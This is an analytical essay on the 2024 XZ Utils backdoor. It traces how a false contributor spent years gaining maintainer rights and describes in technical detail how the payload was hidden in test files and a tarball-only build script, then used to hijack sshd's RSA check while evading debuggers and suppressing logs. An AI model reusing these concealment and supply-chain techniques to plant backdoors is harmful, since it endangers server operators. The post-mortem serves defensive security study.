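# The XZ Utils backdoor and patience as a separate attacker capability

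## What XZ Utils is and how its code reaches Linux machines

The XZ Utils backdoor was a hidden way into Linux servers. Someone using the name Jia Tan, presumably an invented person, put it into two releases of XZ Utils, a free data-compression package, in February and March 2024. Tan had sent the project a first, harmless change on 29 October 2021 and, after more than two years of ordinary work, was one of its maintainers, who can accept changes and publish releases. The backdoor would have let whoever held the attacker's private key run commands on an affected server without logging in. Andres Freund, a database developer at Microsoft, traced slow remote logins on a test system to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March 2024. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, noted with relief that the bad versions had by then got mostly into pre-release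 editions of Linux. Przymus and Durieux (2025), in *Wolves in the Repository*, know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor, and Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024), in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, had found no evidence of one.

### A small library under a great deal of software

XZ Utils makes files smaller without losing any of their content. Its two main parts are xz, a command that users type, and liblzma, a library of code that other programs load to do the same job. Lasse Collin, a Finnish programmer, designed the file format with some helpers between 2005 and 2008. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), which the software engineer Russ Cox compiled in the days after the backdoor was discovered, the format shrinks files to about 70 per cent of the size that gzip, the older standard tool, produces.

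That saving matters to anyone who ships software to millions of machines. Lins and colleagues describe how the programs that install software on the Debian and Red Hat families of Linux came to use XZ Utils, as did the Linux kernel, which uses it to unpack its own image at start-up. Software that another program needs is called a dependency. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) repeats a count of nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that used XZ Utils. The figure is second-hand and best taken as an order of magnitude, but even a tenth as many packages would be a lot to depend on one small project.

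The project was small. Collin had maintained it since 2009, and Przymus and Durieux put its community at around ten active members on its chat channel. When someone on the mailing list complained in June 2022 about the slow pace, Collin answered that his ability to care for the code had been limited, mostly by long-term mental health issues, and reminded people that "this is an unpaid hobby project". After the discovery of the backdoor, two officials of CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote that the burden of security should not fall on an individual maintainer, "as it did in this case to near disastrous effect" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). They wanted the companies that use such software to contribute money or developer time.

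### From a patch to an installed machine

Few people get XZ Utils directly from Collin. Most get it through a Linux distribution such as Debian, Ubuntu or Fedora, a complete operating system that a company or volunteers assemble from thousands of separate projects. Distributions call the original project "upstream". Several people handle a change to XZ Utils before it reaches a server, but fewer examine it than that suggests.

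A change to the XZ Utils code starts as a patch, a file that lists which lines to remove and which to add. Anyone with an email address could send one to the XZ mailing list, and from the end of 2022 contributors increasingly used GitHub, a website that hosts software projects. Other subscribers could read the patch and comment, but nobody asked who the sender was. Lins and colleagues point out that Debian does check the identity of its own package maintainers, who meet in person and show each other documents before they vouch for a new member's cryptographic key. The people upstream who write the software never go through that check.

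The maintainer then reads the patch and merges it, asks for corrections, or leaves it unanswered. Collin alone did this for most of XZ Utils' history. Maintainers can also merge their own work without a second person's approval, unless the project requires it. GitHub has a setting to require such approval, which Lins and colleagues list among the measures that could have made the attack harder.

Merged changes go into the public repository, which stores every version of the code. Git, the program that manages the repository, links each change cryptographically to the one before, so secret changes to the history would be detectable. Google's OSS-Fuzz, an automatic testing service, also fed XZ Utils malformed input, but it is designed to find programming errors rather than malicious code, and maintainers decide which parts of their project it tests. The other safeguard is that anyone can read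 the code, though that doesn't mean many people do. Przymus and Durieux counted 19 active developers on the project in the last phase of the attack, and 322 people after the backdoor became public.

Next comes the release tarball, the archive of source files that a maintainer publishes for each version. In projects written in C, it often differs from the repository because maintainers have long generated some of the build scripts on their own computers and added them to the archive, which saves trouble for everyone who compiles the program later. An extra file in a tarball therefore raises no suspicion, and Tan took advantage of this. According to Collin's own account, Tukaani's *xz backdoor*, Tan created and signed the tarballs of versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, and the code that triggered the backdoor was never in the Git repository. The signatures were genuine, since a signature establishes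 who made an archive and Tan had made these.

GitHub also generates an archive automatically from the repository, without a maintainer's additions, and a distribution could use that one. Lins and colleagues looked at roughly 61 Debian packages on which popular internet-facing server software depends, and found that only ten came from the automatic archive. They could not establish the source of nine, and the remaining forty or so relied on separately made tarballs or other channels. They call the analysis preliminary, and it covers one distribution in the spring of 2024, but it suggests that XZ Utils was ordinary in not using the automatic archive.

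A packager at the distribution downloads the tarball, compiles it into a runnable program, and wraps the result as a package. The backdoor entered the compiled code at this point and remained in the finished package, according to *xz Backdoor CVE-2024-3094* (2024) by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. For *A Study of Malware Prevention in Linux Distributions* (2024), Vu, Dunlap and colleagues asked seven maintainers from five distributions what they check at this stage. Most named signing and reproducible builds, an effort to make compilation consistent enough that independent people who compile the same source get an identical program and can thus detect tampering in between. Only Wolfi, a young distribution, scanned its packages for malicious code before publishing them. Three of the study's researchers disclose that they work for the company that maintains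 Wolfi.

Reproducible builds are useful against someone who breaks into a distribution's build machines. They would not have helped here, since everyone who compiled Tan's tarball under the same conditions would have got the same backdoor.

Several interviewees told Vu and colleagues that when distributions release software slowly and in stages, there is time for scrutiny, which acts as a passive defence. Debian, for instance, moves a new version through an "unstable" and a "testing" edition before it reaches the "stable" one that most servers run. Version 5.6.0 of XZ Utils entered unstable on 26 February 2024 and testing on 5 March, but never reached stable. openSUSE Tumbleweed, a distribution that passes on new versions almost at once, carried the backdoored releases from 7 to 28 March, according to The Hacker News (2024).

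Finally, an administrator's machine fetches the package, confirms that the distribution signed it, and installs it. Hardly any administrators read the source code, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to. They replace a compromised version through the same channel. CISA's *Reported Supply Chain Compromise Affecting XZ Utils Data Compression Library, CVE-2024-3094* (2024) advised users on 29 March to go back to an uncompromised version such as 5.4.6.

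From the tarball onward, nearly every routine check concerned where the bytes came from. The maintainer, who was Tan for these two releases, was responsible for judging whether they were harmless.

### Why a login server loaded a compression library

An attacker's route from a compression tool to control of a server went through sshd, the OpenSSH server program that administrators use to log in to machines remotely. sshd accepts connections from the network and has full rights over the machine. OpenSSH itself does not use liblzma.

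The link came from Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other distributions, which patched sshd (altered its source before compiling it) to load libsystemd, a library that belongs to systemd. Most distributions start their services with systemd, which launches and supervises everything else on the machine. A service can notify systemd once it is ready, so that nothing that relies on it starts too early, and the usual way to send this signal was a function in libsystemd. openSUSE said it made its own change to sshd because these signals prevent race conditions, which are faults that depend on which of two events happens first.

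libsystemd depended on liblzma. A program that loads a library also loads whatever that library needs, and all of it runs in the same memory with the same rights. liblzma had therefore become a transitive dependency of sshd, one that sshd needed only through libsystemd. Neither the OpenSSH developers nor Collin had chosen this. Someone reading the source of either project would not have found the connection, because it existed only in the packages that certain distributions built.

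Arch Linux, Gentoo and NixOS did not patch sshd this way, as *Timeline of the xz open source attack* notes. The Hacker News lists Arch installation media and images among those that contained the compromised versions of XZ Utils, but sshd on Arch never loaded liblzma. An Arch machine could therefore have the compromised library on disk without being open to the known attack through sshd.

Przymus and Durieux think the attacker probably chose XZ Utils because of the link to systemd, and because it was a quiet project with a single developer. This is a sensible guess based on the outcome. The link has since been removed in several places. Ubuntu took libsystemd out of sshd, citing the backdoor and adding that the fewer dependencies sshd has, the better. OpenSSH's *Call for testing* for version 9.8 announced a small built-in notification function that does not need libsystemd, so distributions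 no longer have a reason to add the library for that purpose.

### Patience, calendar time, effort and persistence cost

So the attacker needed to become a maintainer, and did so by waiting. The word "patience" covers several things here that are worth distinguishing.

Suppose a man wants the key to a tennis club's cash box. He joins under a false name, pays his dues, and spends six hours a month mending nets and painting lines. After three years the committee makes him treasurer.

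The calendar time of his scheme is the three years between its start and its payoff, however little work he does in them. The effort is the 216 hours of work it takes, which is less than six full working weeks. His persistence cost is the dues and the six hours it takes each month to keep the false identity active and credible, without which the members would forget him. His patience is his readiness and ability to delay the payoff, measured by the longest wait he would accept. If he would have given up only after five years, his patience is five years, even though three were enough.

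Calendar time is the easiest measure to establish for XZ Utils. Tan's first patch came two years and five months before Freund's discovery on 28 March 2024. (Przymus and Durieux write 2.6 years, but their own first and last dates give the shorter figure.) The attack had yielded nothing by then, so the record gives only a lower bound on the attacker's patience. The effort is harder to measure. Only eight of Tan's commits, the individual changes recorded in the repository, contained malicious code, and most of the lines Tan changed were documentation and translations. Some of that work probably served only to keep Tan visible and welcome as a contributor.

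Most writing on the case doesn't separate the attacker's patience from its sophistication and resources. Przymus and Durieux, for example, mention "patience and sophistication" together. Lins and colleagues speculate from the attack's complexity and duration that a highly sophisticated organisation with stable funding was behind it. The complexity is fair evidence for that, since somebody had to write the backdoor. The duration is weaker evidence, because people of modest means can wait for years if keeping an attack going takes few resources, while a wealthy agency that must show results by the end of the year may not be able to wait.

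Security planners tend to rank attackers on a single scale, from amateurs to the best-funded states. RAND, the American research institute, uses five levels, each combining people, skill, time and budget. If an attacker can wait instead of spending money or using exploits, what does a single ranking miss?

The question matters to people who guard model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model. A lab may correctly judge that a group is too weak to break in this year, and still install a library next year that the group has been working on under another name since 2024.

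## How a false contributor gained control of the project

Someone registered the GitHub account JiaT75 on 26 January 2021, nine months before the name Jia Tan reached the XZ mailing list. The date comes from *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident*, an analysis published on Securelist by the security company Kaspersky. Nobody has shown that the account's owner already had XZ Utils in mind, but if so, the operation took about 37 months to reach its first backdoored release, and only the last 28 were publicly visible in the XZ project.

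Tan's first known contribution to any project was to libarchive, a library that reads and writes archive files, and it looks more suspicious than the early patches to XZ Utils. Schneier (2024), in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, quotes an Ars Technica report that Tan replaced a printing function with a variant long known to be less secure. Nobody noticed at the time. The change is grounds for suspicion but doesn't prove malice, since a careless beginner might have done the same.

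### Harmless patches to a quiet project

Tan's first patch to XZ Utils, on 29 October 2021, added a small file that sets how text editors format the code. A month later Tan sent a fix for an apparent problem with reproducible builds. More patches followed, and Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* describes them as fine even in retrospect. Tan also began to review other people's patches, and Przymus and Durieux think the reviews were reasonable, including those of fairly complicated code.

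Anyone on the mailing list could have done these things, and doing them gave Tan no rights over the project. But Lasse Collin, the maintainer, could see a record of competent work under one name, when little else was happening. By late April 2022, Collin had accepted four of Tan's patches.

The sources disagree about the date of the first accepted change, though the difference does not affect the rest of the account. Cox says Collin merged it on 7 February 2022, while Przymus and Durieux date Tan's first commit to 21 January and the first one the project accepted to 22 February. Part of the disagreement arises because Git records separate dates for when someone wrote a change and when someone added it to the repository. Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, checked both dates and found that the earliest change in Tan's name was written in late January 2022 but not added to the repository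 until July.

### Eight emails about a slow maintainer

On 19 April 2022 Tan sent another patch. Within about a week someone called Jigar Kumar, a stranger to the list, complained that patches "spend years on this mailing list". Securelist reproduces six messages from Kumar between late April and 22 June, and two from a second stranger, Dennis Ens. Most people who have studied the case think both were sock puppets, false accounts that make one party's wishes look like several people's. If so, the known part of the campaign against Collin consisted of eight short emails.

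Ens started politely. On 19 May he asked whether the Java version of XZ, a separate project Collin also looked after, still had a maintainer, since a question from the week before had gone unanswered. Collin apologised the same day. He wrote that Tan had been helping him off the mailing list and might have a bigger role in future, because his own resources were too limited and something had to change.

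Kumar was ruder. On 27 May he complained that Tan's patch had waited for over a month, and on 7 June he wrote in the Java thread that there would be no progress without a new maintainer because the current one had lost interest. Collin replied the next day with the message about his mental health and his unpaid hobby project. He also mentioned Tan again, saying that perhaps Tan would have a bigger role, "we'll see".

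A week later Kumar accused Collin of choking his own repository and asked why the change of maintainer had to wait for version 5.4.0. Ens wrote on 21 June that he was sorry about Collin's mental health issues, but that Collin should be aware of his own limits and "the community desires more". He suggested that Collin hand over either the C version or the Java version and concentrate on the other. The next day Kumar asked Tan why Tan couldn't commit the waiting patch. On 29 June Collin told the list that Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already" and that a change in maintainership was in progress.

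Tan now had the maintainer's public endorsement, but no new technical rights. From then on, other developers had reason to treat Tan's opinions on XZ Utils as the project's position.

The pressure probably brought the handover forward and made Collin feel worse about the delay, but he had wanted help before Kumar wrote to him. Cox concludes that the pressure worked, but the order of the emails suggests a more modest effect. Collin brought up a bigger role for Tan on 19 May, nearly three weeks before anyone on the list demanded a new maintainer. In his message of 29 June, which Mensching (2024) quotes in *A Microcosm of the interactions in Open Source projects*, he said that he had long been thinking about finding a co-maintainer or passing the projects on. The difficulty was finding someone with the skills, the time and enough long-term interest.

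He lacked a candidate. Mensching, who has felt the same pressure from users, points out that neither complainer offered to do any work, which left Tan as the only person in the thread who had. Tan had already spent half a year contributing ordinary but useful patches. These mattered more than the eight emails from strangers, which could not have made Tan a maintainer on their own.

The division of labour afterwards was close to one Ens had proposed. Tan worked almost entirely on the C version, the one that matters to Linux distributions. Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source projects, counts only four commits by Tan in the Java version, compared with 326 by Collin.

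### From contributor to maintainer

Over the summer Tan began answering questions on the list as someone in charge of the next release, and on 27 September 2022 Tan posted a summary of what version 5.4.0 would contain. On 28 October Tan joined the project's organisation on GitHub, the shared account that holds its repositories. Cox notes that membership gives no special access by itself, but a person must be a member before receiving any.

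Tan first gained practical power on 30 November, when Collin replaced his own address for bug reports with a shared one that forwarded to both of them. Tan would now see users' reports as soon as Collin did. This was useful to someone who planned to put a fault into the software, because the first person to notice something odd might well write to that address.

In December the project moved its development to GitHub. Przymus and Durieux write that Tan created both the organisation and the repository on 12 December and therefore owned them, and that during the move Tan wrote a form for problem reports that listed Tan's address but not Collin's. The date for the organisation can't be right if Tan joined it in October. The move put the work within Tan's reach, whoever set it up. Collin stated on Tukaani, the project's website, that Tan only ever had access to things hosted on GitHub, while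 the older repositories at git.tukaani.org stayed under Collin's sole control.

On 30 December 2022, fourteen months after the first patch, Tan merged a batch of commits directly into the repository, which is the earliest firm proof of commit access in Cox's timeline. Evan Boehs's *Everything I know about the XZ backdoor* (2024), another early timeline, dated Tan's first merge to 7 January 2023, but Nealon checked the repository and found that Tan had already merged a pull request (a proposed change on GitHub) in December without anyone else's review. Tan could now change the public code without asking Collin, but this access had limits. Rewriting the project's history would have required a forced overwrite of the repository, and Collin detected none on the main branches after the move.

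Tan gained the right to publish releases in 2023, though here too the accounts conflict. Przymus and Durieux date Tan's first release to 13 December 2022, while Cox credits Tan with building version 5.4.2 on 18 March 2023. Collin's later review of all Tan's work, also on Tukaani, resolves the conflict. Tan signed the tag for 5.4.2, the marker in the repository that fixes which code belongs to a version, but Collin made and signed the tarball. The first tarballs Tan made were for versions 5.2.12 and 5.4.3. Distributions mostly build from the tarball, so the right to publish it was probably the most valuable one Tan acquired. Collin has checked the tarballs Tan made before 5.6.0 and found nothing malicious.

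On 20 March 2023, two days after the 5.4.2 release, Tan changed the settings of OSS-Fuzz, Google's automatic testing service, so that its bug reports for XZ Utils went to Tan. Such reports naturally go to a project's most active maintainer, so nobody had a reason to object. The change also meant that if the tests detected something Tan had planted, Tan would be told and could decide how to respond. In July Tan had the service disable a feature that the backdoor later relied on. Cox allows that this may have been innocent, since Tan gave a technical reason for it.

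The website was the last part of the project that Tan took over. On 19 January 2024 Tan moved the XZ Utils home page to GitHub's free web hosting, which gave Tan control over what visitors read there, including whom to contact. The request that prompted the move came from an account that Przymus and Durieux single out as lacking a credible history on GitHub. Collin still owned the domain name. He presumably set up the link to the new page himself, and he could undo it, as he did after the backdoor was discovered. Tan therefore never had complete control of the project, though the backdoor didn't require it.

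Tan's role was still growing when the attack ended. On 20 March 2024, when the backdoor was already in released versions, Collin proposed listing Tan beside him in the Linux kernel's records as a maintainer of its XZ code.

Tan had commit access for almost fourteen months before version 5.6.0 came out on 24 February 2024, and had taken about as long to get it. Some of those fourteen months went on work that nobody could see, because somebody had to write the backdoor. A change that the backdoor needed, submitted under the name Hans Jansen, entered the code only in June 2023, so the attack wasn't ready when Tan got access. Przymus and Durieux also think that Tan timed the attack to upcoming Red Hat and Debian releases, so some of the time may have been spent waiting for a date. An outsider cannot determine how much time went on each.

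### What the work consisted of

Przymus and Durieux made the fullest measurement of what Tan did in this time. They collected 1,020 commits from the repository, 2,944 events from GitHub's public logs (such as comments, reviews and pull requests) and 307 messages from the mailing list. A program labelled each of 91,263 changed lines as code, documentation, tests or translation, and the researchers read and classified the conversations by hand. They also looked up 62 email addresses in Have I Been Pwned, a database of addresses found in data leaks.

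The researchers divide the attack into five phases. In the first, from October 2021, Tan proposes patches and reviews code. In the second, from early 2022, Tan's changes are accepted. The third begins with the move to GitHub in December 2022, after which Tan becomes the project's main contributor and announces its releases. The fourth starts with Jansen's change in June 2023, and the fifth with the first commit connected to the backdoor, in January 2024. The researchers chose these boundaries knowing how the attack ended. A maintainer at the time would have had no reason to think a new phase had begun in June 2023.

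Tan mostly wrote code in 2022, spent 2023 largely on maintenance such as translations and the automatic build system, and returned to code in early 2024. Przymus and Durieux think the large share of documentation and translation work was an easy way to stay visible, because such changes require less involvement and attract less scrutiny. They noticed signs that Tan used a grammar checker and other tools to find things to fix, and they suspect Tan used machine translation because the work covered so many languages.

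That suspicion looks weak given Collin's review. He reports on Tukaani that the translation files are sound and that he understands why they differ from the translators' originals. He says the differences are often only in spacing, and that the project had discussed most of them with the translators. The release procedure also updates these files automatically to match the current source code, so many of the changed lines counted as a person's translation work may have been generated by a program in a few seconds. Tan did work on the documentation, and Collin's notes for February 2023 list several series of improved descriptions of the library's functions. But line counts are a better measure of what changed in the repository than of how Tan spent the time.

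The same caution applies to a comparison in *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (Welsh, Finnsson and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that Tan changed an average of 132 lines each time a commit touched a file, compared with 47 for Collin, and treats the difference as a possible warning sign. Tan's figures vary very widely, which suggests that a few huge changes account for much of the average. Bulk documentation updates would produce that pattern in anyone's record.

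Collin, like Przymus and Durieux, counts eight malicious commits. He went through almost all of Tan's other contributions to make sure they were not malicious. He published a first version of his notes in mid-April 2024 and a finished one at the end of May.

The notes are informative because they are dull. Month after month, Collin's usual verdict is "OK". His complaints are the kind any maintainer has about a colleague, such as a memory leak in a test, or a fix in January 2023 that broke something else and needed repair in November. Collin thought some of Tan's additions were useless, but Tan kept insisting until Collin gave in. When the 5.4.5 tarball had the wrong file-ownership data, Collin suspected that Tan had run the wrong command, and Tan would not admit it. Collin compared the archive with one he had built himself, found no other differences and let the release go ahead.

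Collin was still checking Tan's work in detail a few versions before the attack, and the same comparison on 5.6.0 should have shown him at least that one build script differed from his own copy. But the way he explained oddities had changed by then. After two years of small errors with harmless causes, he had good reason to expect that the next one would have a harmless cause too.

### Which of the other accounts belonged to the operation

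Whoever used Tan's account certainly signed and published the two backdoored tarballs. Kumar and Ens probably worked for the same operation, though this is an inference.

Brian Krebs, a security journalist whom Cox cites, observed that many of the email addresses involved never appeared anywhere else on the internet, even in data breaches, and never wrote to the XZ list again. Securelist adds that Tan, Kumar and Ens all used free email services, followed similar patterns of name and number, and made similar mistakes in English. It also finds the mix of names a little forced, since they point to Singapore or Malaysia, India and northern Europe. Lucas (2024) called Kumar "a likely fake person" on a Debian mailing list that March, but only wondered whether Ens was fake too.

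Each of these signs is weak on its own. People who join a list to complain often use a spare address and then leave, and many developers write imperfect English. Kumar and Ens were also not the only newcomers. Przymus and Durieux counted eight new people on the mailing list during the second phase, in addition to 29 earlier ones, and six of the eight were active only in that phase. They found no direct links between the suspicious accounts.

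The case against Hans Jansen is stronger. Jansen's patches in June 2023 supplied a mechanism that the backdoor later needed. Collin reworked them, Tan merged the result, and Jansen disappeared. On 25 March 2024, the name reappeared in a request that Debian adopt version 5.6.1, the second backdoored release. Within about a day, two more accounts with name-and-number addresses wrote in support. When a Debian developer questioned how the update was being handled, one of these accounts replied that people should stop debating policy and fix the problem. An innocent Jansen would have had to contribute the right piece by chance, lose interest, and then return to campaign for the compromised version alongside accounts that closely resembled Kumar and Ens. Even so, Przymus and Durieux leave open whether the original patches were a genuine improvement.

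Securelist offers three explanations for the affair. A small team may have run the operation over three years, or one person may have managed all the identities. In the third, Tan was an honest contributor whom a small team manipulated early in 2024, and the rude emails of 2022 were a coincidence. Securelist calls the basis for choosing among the three shaky, but the third depends most on luck, because both the handover and the right technical groundwork would have had to happen before any attacker was involved.

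Welsh and colleagues examined whether Tan could have been more than one person. They measured features of the text in Tan's GitHub issues, such as sentence length, punctuation and emotional tone, and had a program sort the texts by style. The texts separated best into two groups, one common in early 2023 and again around the time of the backdoor, the other from the middle of 2023. The researchers take this as a hint of two writers, but it is weak evidence. The method always produces groups, so it cannot show that there was only one author. Tone was also one of the features used for sorting, so it is unsurprising that one group was more cheerful than the other. One person's writing might well split the same way if they wrote about new features in spring and bugs in autumn.

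### Why an honest newcomer would have looked the same

Nealon ran a rough test of whether Tan's record stood out by comparing the public history of XZ Utils with that of 19 other projects on which systemd depends. The search was for people who had merged their own pull requests without review soon after they first contributed. Of 1,996 people who had submitted a pull request, 40 had at some point merged their own work without review. Removing long-standing contributors and a few odd cases left four people. One was Tan, who had taken ten months to reach that stage. The other three were honest, and two of them had got there faster, in two months and seven months.

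A second search looked for people who had written an unusually large share of a project's commits in a short part of its history. Tan had written 17.4 per cent of all XZ Utils commits during 12.5 per cent of the project's life. The filters again left four names, and the three besides Tan were innocent. Nealon regards both searches as useful because they reduce thousands of contributors to a handful that a person could investigate. They do, but Nealon chose the filters knowing that they had to keep Tan on the list. Together, the two searches flagged five honest developers and one attacker, in a sample built around a known attack. Across all of open source, where attackers of this kind must be far rarer, nearly everyone on such a list would be innocent.

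The pressure emails looked just as ordinary. Mensching presents the whole thread as a typical exchange between users who make demands and a maintainer who does everything, and was unsure a day after the discovery whether to count Kumar as an accomplice. People have also found false clues in hindsight. Some observers thought one commit suspicious because its time zone didn't match that of Collin, its supposed author. Collin explains on Tukaani that Tan had put the commit in Collin's name by agreement, because Collin had done a significant part of the work.

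Przymus and Durieux mention two things that might have seemed strange at the time: how quickly Tan's expertise grew and how many hours Tan gave to a small project. But an enthusiastic young programmer would also learn quickly and work long hours. A maintainer who questions such people too closely will lose some of them, and Collin had no one else to turn to.

Nealon could clear the honest developers of suspicion only by using facts from outside their contribution records. One had taken over a project after meeting the previous maintainer in person. Others used the email address of a known employer, or appeared on a project's website as long-standing contributors. Tan had no such evidence, but many honest people who prefer to work under an alias also have none, and Nealon warns against presuming that these people mean harm.

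## How the backdoor was hidden and what it did

On 23 February 2024, Tan used maintainer rights to add several test files to the XZ Utils repository, two of which contained the backdoor, and published version 5.6.0 a day later. A modified build script, included only in the release tarball, unpacked the backdoor when a distribution compiled the package. Neither part did anything without the other, so someone who read only the repository or only the build scripts would have seen at most half of the attack.

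### A payload that nobody could read as source

A compression library must handle damaged files, so its developers test it on good and bad sample files. XZ Utils had a directory of these long before Tan arrived. According to a note there, people had made many of the samples by hand, byte by byte, and there was no better source code than the files themselves. Russ Cox, in *The xz attack shell script* (2024), calls this a fact of life for such libraries. The directory gave Tan a public place to put unreadable data where no reviewer would ask for the source.

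One of Tan's two files was labelled as a corrupt sample. It had three compressed sections, and the middle one was damaged. The damage was real, but someone had made it by systematically swapping certain byte values, and swapping them back turned the section into a short script. The other file decompressed without errors into what looked like junk. The short script discarded some stretches of the junk and decoded the rest into a longer script, which decrypted the payload, a little under 90 kilobytes of compiled machine code.

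These files served as tests, because the project's test program automatically tries to decompress every file in their directory. This made them better cover for the backdoor. Freund wrote in his warning that no test in version 5.6.0 used them, which Collin's review on Tukaani corrects.

Hiding the backdoor in these files had a weakness, because Tan needed a reason each time they had to change. Collin's notes date the first preparatory commit to January 2024. He had mentioned a compression setting to Tan around then, and he now thinks the remark gave Tan an excuse to update part of the backdoor. In March, Tan had to replace both files because of a fault in the payload. Tan made this sound like good maintenance by explaining in the commit message that the originals came from random data on Tan's machine, and that a fixed starting value would make the new ones reproducible.

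Version 5.6.1 reduced the need for excuses to rewrite existing test files. Its hidden script also searched the test directory for scripts marked in a particular way and would have run any it found, though none existed yet. Cox thinks this was a way to update the backdoor, since adding a test file attracts less attention than rewriting one. Tan evidently planned to maintain the backdoor for some time.

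### A build script that existed only in the tarball

Before anyone compiles XZ Utils, a configuration script examines the machine and writes build instructions for it. Developers assemble this script from small helper files, many of which normally exist only in the tarball. The tarball of 5.6.0 contained an altered copy of a standard helper. Tan had raised its version number, updated its copyright year and added some lines that are hard to understand, as most lines in such files are. Cox compared the two versions and thinks the changes would have looked fairly plausible to anyone who checked.

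The version number may also have kept Tan's copy from being replaced if a distribution rebuilt the configuration script as a precaution. The tool that regenerates such helpers apparently keeps whichever copy has the higher number.

The repository contained one small trace of the helper. According to the chronology in Securelist's *XZ backdoor story*, the helper's name appeared on the list of files that Git should ignore on 15 February. Lins and colleagues consider this an essential step in the preparation. But Collin says the entry is correct, because the normal build process creates a file of that name. A reviewer who questioned the change would have received an accurate, ordinary explanation.

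Sources disagree about which archives were malicious. Securelist writes that only those from the project's own website contained the malicious helper, and that the releases on GitHub were harmless. This looks like a misunderstanding, since only the archives GitHub generated automatically were clean. Freund's report links to the GitHub release pages, and Lins and colleagues describe four archives there that Tan had uploaded by hand.

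*Build Code is Still Code* (2026), a paper on poisoned build processes, notes that a direct change to the C source would have been obvious. To find this attack, a reader would have had to compare the tarball with the repository, pick out one helper among the many legitimate differences, understand its extra lines, and then decode two test files. The test files do nothing without the helper. Collin's project later decided not to remove them from the repository's history, since the main benefit would have been fewer antivirus warnings.

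### From the tarball into liblzma

The hidden script first checked the build environment. It continued only on Linux machines with the common x86-64 processor type, with the GNU compiler and linker, and only when the build was for a Debian or RPM package (RPM is the Red Hat family's format). If any check failed, the script stopped silently and the build produced a clean library.

Freund suspected that the condition about packages was meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. It also hid the backdoor from the project's own developers, who could compile the malicious tarball on their laptops and get a clean liblzma. In practice, the distributions' packaging systems built the backdoor into the library.

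When the conditions were right, the script added lines in scattered places to the build instructions so that it would run again during compilation. On this second run, it unpacked the payload and made a temporary, altered copy of one genuine source file. This altered copy was never in the repository or the tarball. It redirected a harmless call, which checks what the processor can do, to a payload function whose name differed by one underscore. The script compiled the copy together with the payload, put the result where the build expected the ordinary compiled file, and deleted its temporary files.

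Cox's walkthrough shows that the backdoor was ingeniously hidden but carelessly written in places. The first script in 5.6.1 checks five times in a row that it is running on Linux, and a later line meant to check the same thing does nothing because it is missing some spaces. The attacker was also working on software that other people kept changing. On 11 January 2024, Collin renamed a source file that the finished script looks for by name. Cox assumes that the attacker had been developing the backdoor well before then and had to adapt it after the rename.

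### How the payload took over a check in sshd

When a program such as sshd starts, the dynamic loader, a component of the operating system, loads the program's libraries into memory and fills in tables with the address of each function the program will call. Anyone who can alter an entry can substitute a different function. To prevent this, many programs now have the loader complete the tables at startup and then make them read-only.

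The attacker used ifunc, short for GNU indirect function, to run code before the tables were locked. This feature lets a library offer several versions of a function and choose one at start-up. XZ Utils used it for checksums, short numbers that help a program detect changes in data. The fastest way to calculate them requires instructions that only newer processors have, so a small function called a resolver checks what the processor supports and returns the address of a suitable version. The loader has to call the resolver to complete the tables, so a library that uses ifunc can run some of its own code while the tables can still be changed, before sshd starts its own work.

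Because of the underscore, the resolver's call to check the processor now went to the payload. The protective measure helped the attacker because it made the loader fill in every address at the start, which guaranteed that the payload would run in time. Without the measure, the loader might have called the resolver much later or never. The hidden build script added the setting for it to liblzma if it was missing.

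The attacker wanted to replace a function that checks RSA signatures (RSA is a widely used system of public-key cryptography). That function belongs to a different library, which the loader usually reached after liblzma, so the function's address was not yet in the table when the payload ran. The payload therefore registered itself with an auditing feature of the loader, which developers can use to follow each function lookup. When the loader came to the RSA function, the payload wrote its own address into the table and removed itself from the auditing feature. The loader then locked the table with the false address inside.

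The payload did all this only when it was running in sshd under ordinary conditions. It stayed inactive if someone had started the program from a terminal or turned on certain debugging options, and it could detect some debuggers. Freund saw no slowdown when he first started sshd by hand, even though the compromised library was installed. The payload also did not store the function names it looked for as readable text, so a text search would not have found them.

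### One private key

The RSA function was a useful one for the attacker to replace because an outsider can make sshd call it. SSH, the protocol for remote logins, supports certificates, in which a third party vouches for a user's key. Each certificate includes the public key of whoever signed it. Freund explained in a follow-up message that sshd verifies a certificate's signature before checking whether it accepts that type of key. An outsider can therefore make the RSA function process a key they chose, however the administrator has configured the server.

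An RSA public key consists mostly of one very large number. The attacker could send an encrypted message in place of this number, and the redirected function would try to decrypt it. The message also needed a valid signature, which the payload checked against its own public key. Only the holder of the matching private key could produce that signature. If the signature was wrong, the payload passed the request to the genuine RSA function and sshd responded normally.

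Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, described this arrangement within two days of Freund's warning, in notes that Alexander Patrakov (2024) forwarded to the same mailing list. In this preliminary reading, Valsorda stressed that the backdoor ran commands rather than bypassing the login. Securelist's *Hook analysis* later found that it could do both. The attacker could run a command with full rights before any login, or make the server accept any password or a fake key and then log in like a normal user.

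Each message was also valid for only one server, because the signature covered a fingerprint of that server's key. Someone who recorded the attacker's traffic could not use it to get into another server.

The attacker hid even the public key, though it can't be used for signing. The payload rebuilt the key from 456 ordinary-looking machine instructions, each representing one bit. At first, it seemed to the Securelist analysts that the attacker had generated a public key before its private key, which should be impossible.

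Most security flaws can be exploited by anyone who finds them, but this backdoor worked only for someone with a single key. The attacker could therefore control how often it was used and how much evidence it produced. If a second group had been able to use it, the attacker could not have stopped them from using it often or carelessly. Each clumsy break-in would have given some administrator a reason to look closely at sshd, and one thorough investigation would have been enough to expose the operation. With sole control, the attacker could have used the backdoor against a handful of valuable servers and then left it alone for a year. An attacker willing to wait years for a backdoor would have good reason to want one that could lie idle like this.

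Valsorda pointed out that a server with the backdoor behaves normally towards everyone without the attacker's key, so nobody could write a reliable scanner to find such servers over the network. The payload could also suppress log messages, and it rewrote records of successful logins as failed ones. Servers on the public internet receive failed login attempts all day, so a few more would hardly stand out.

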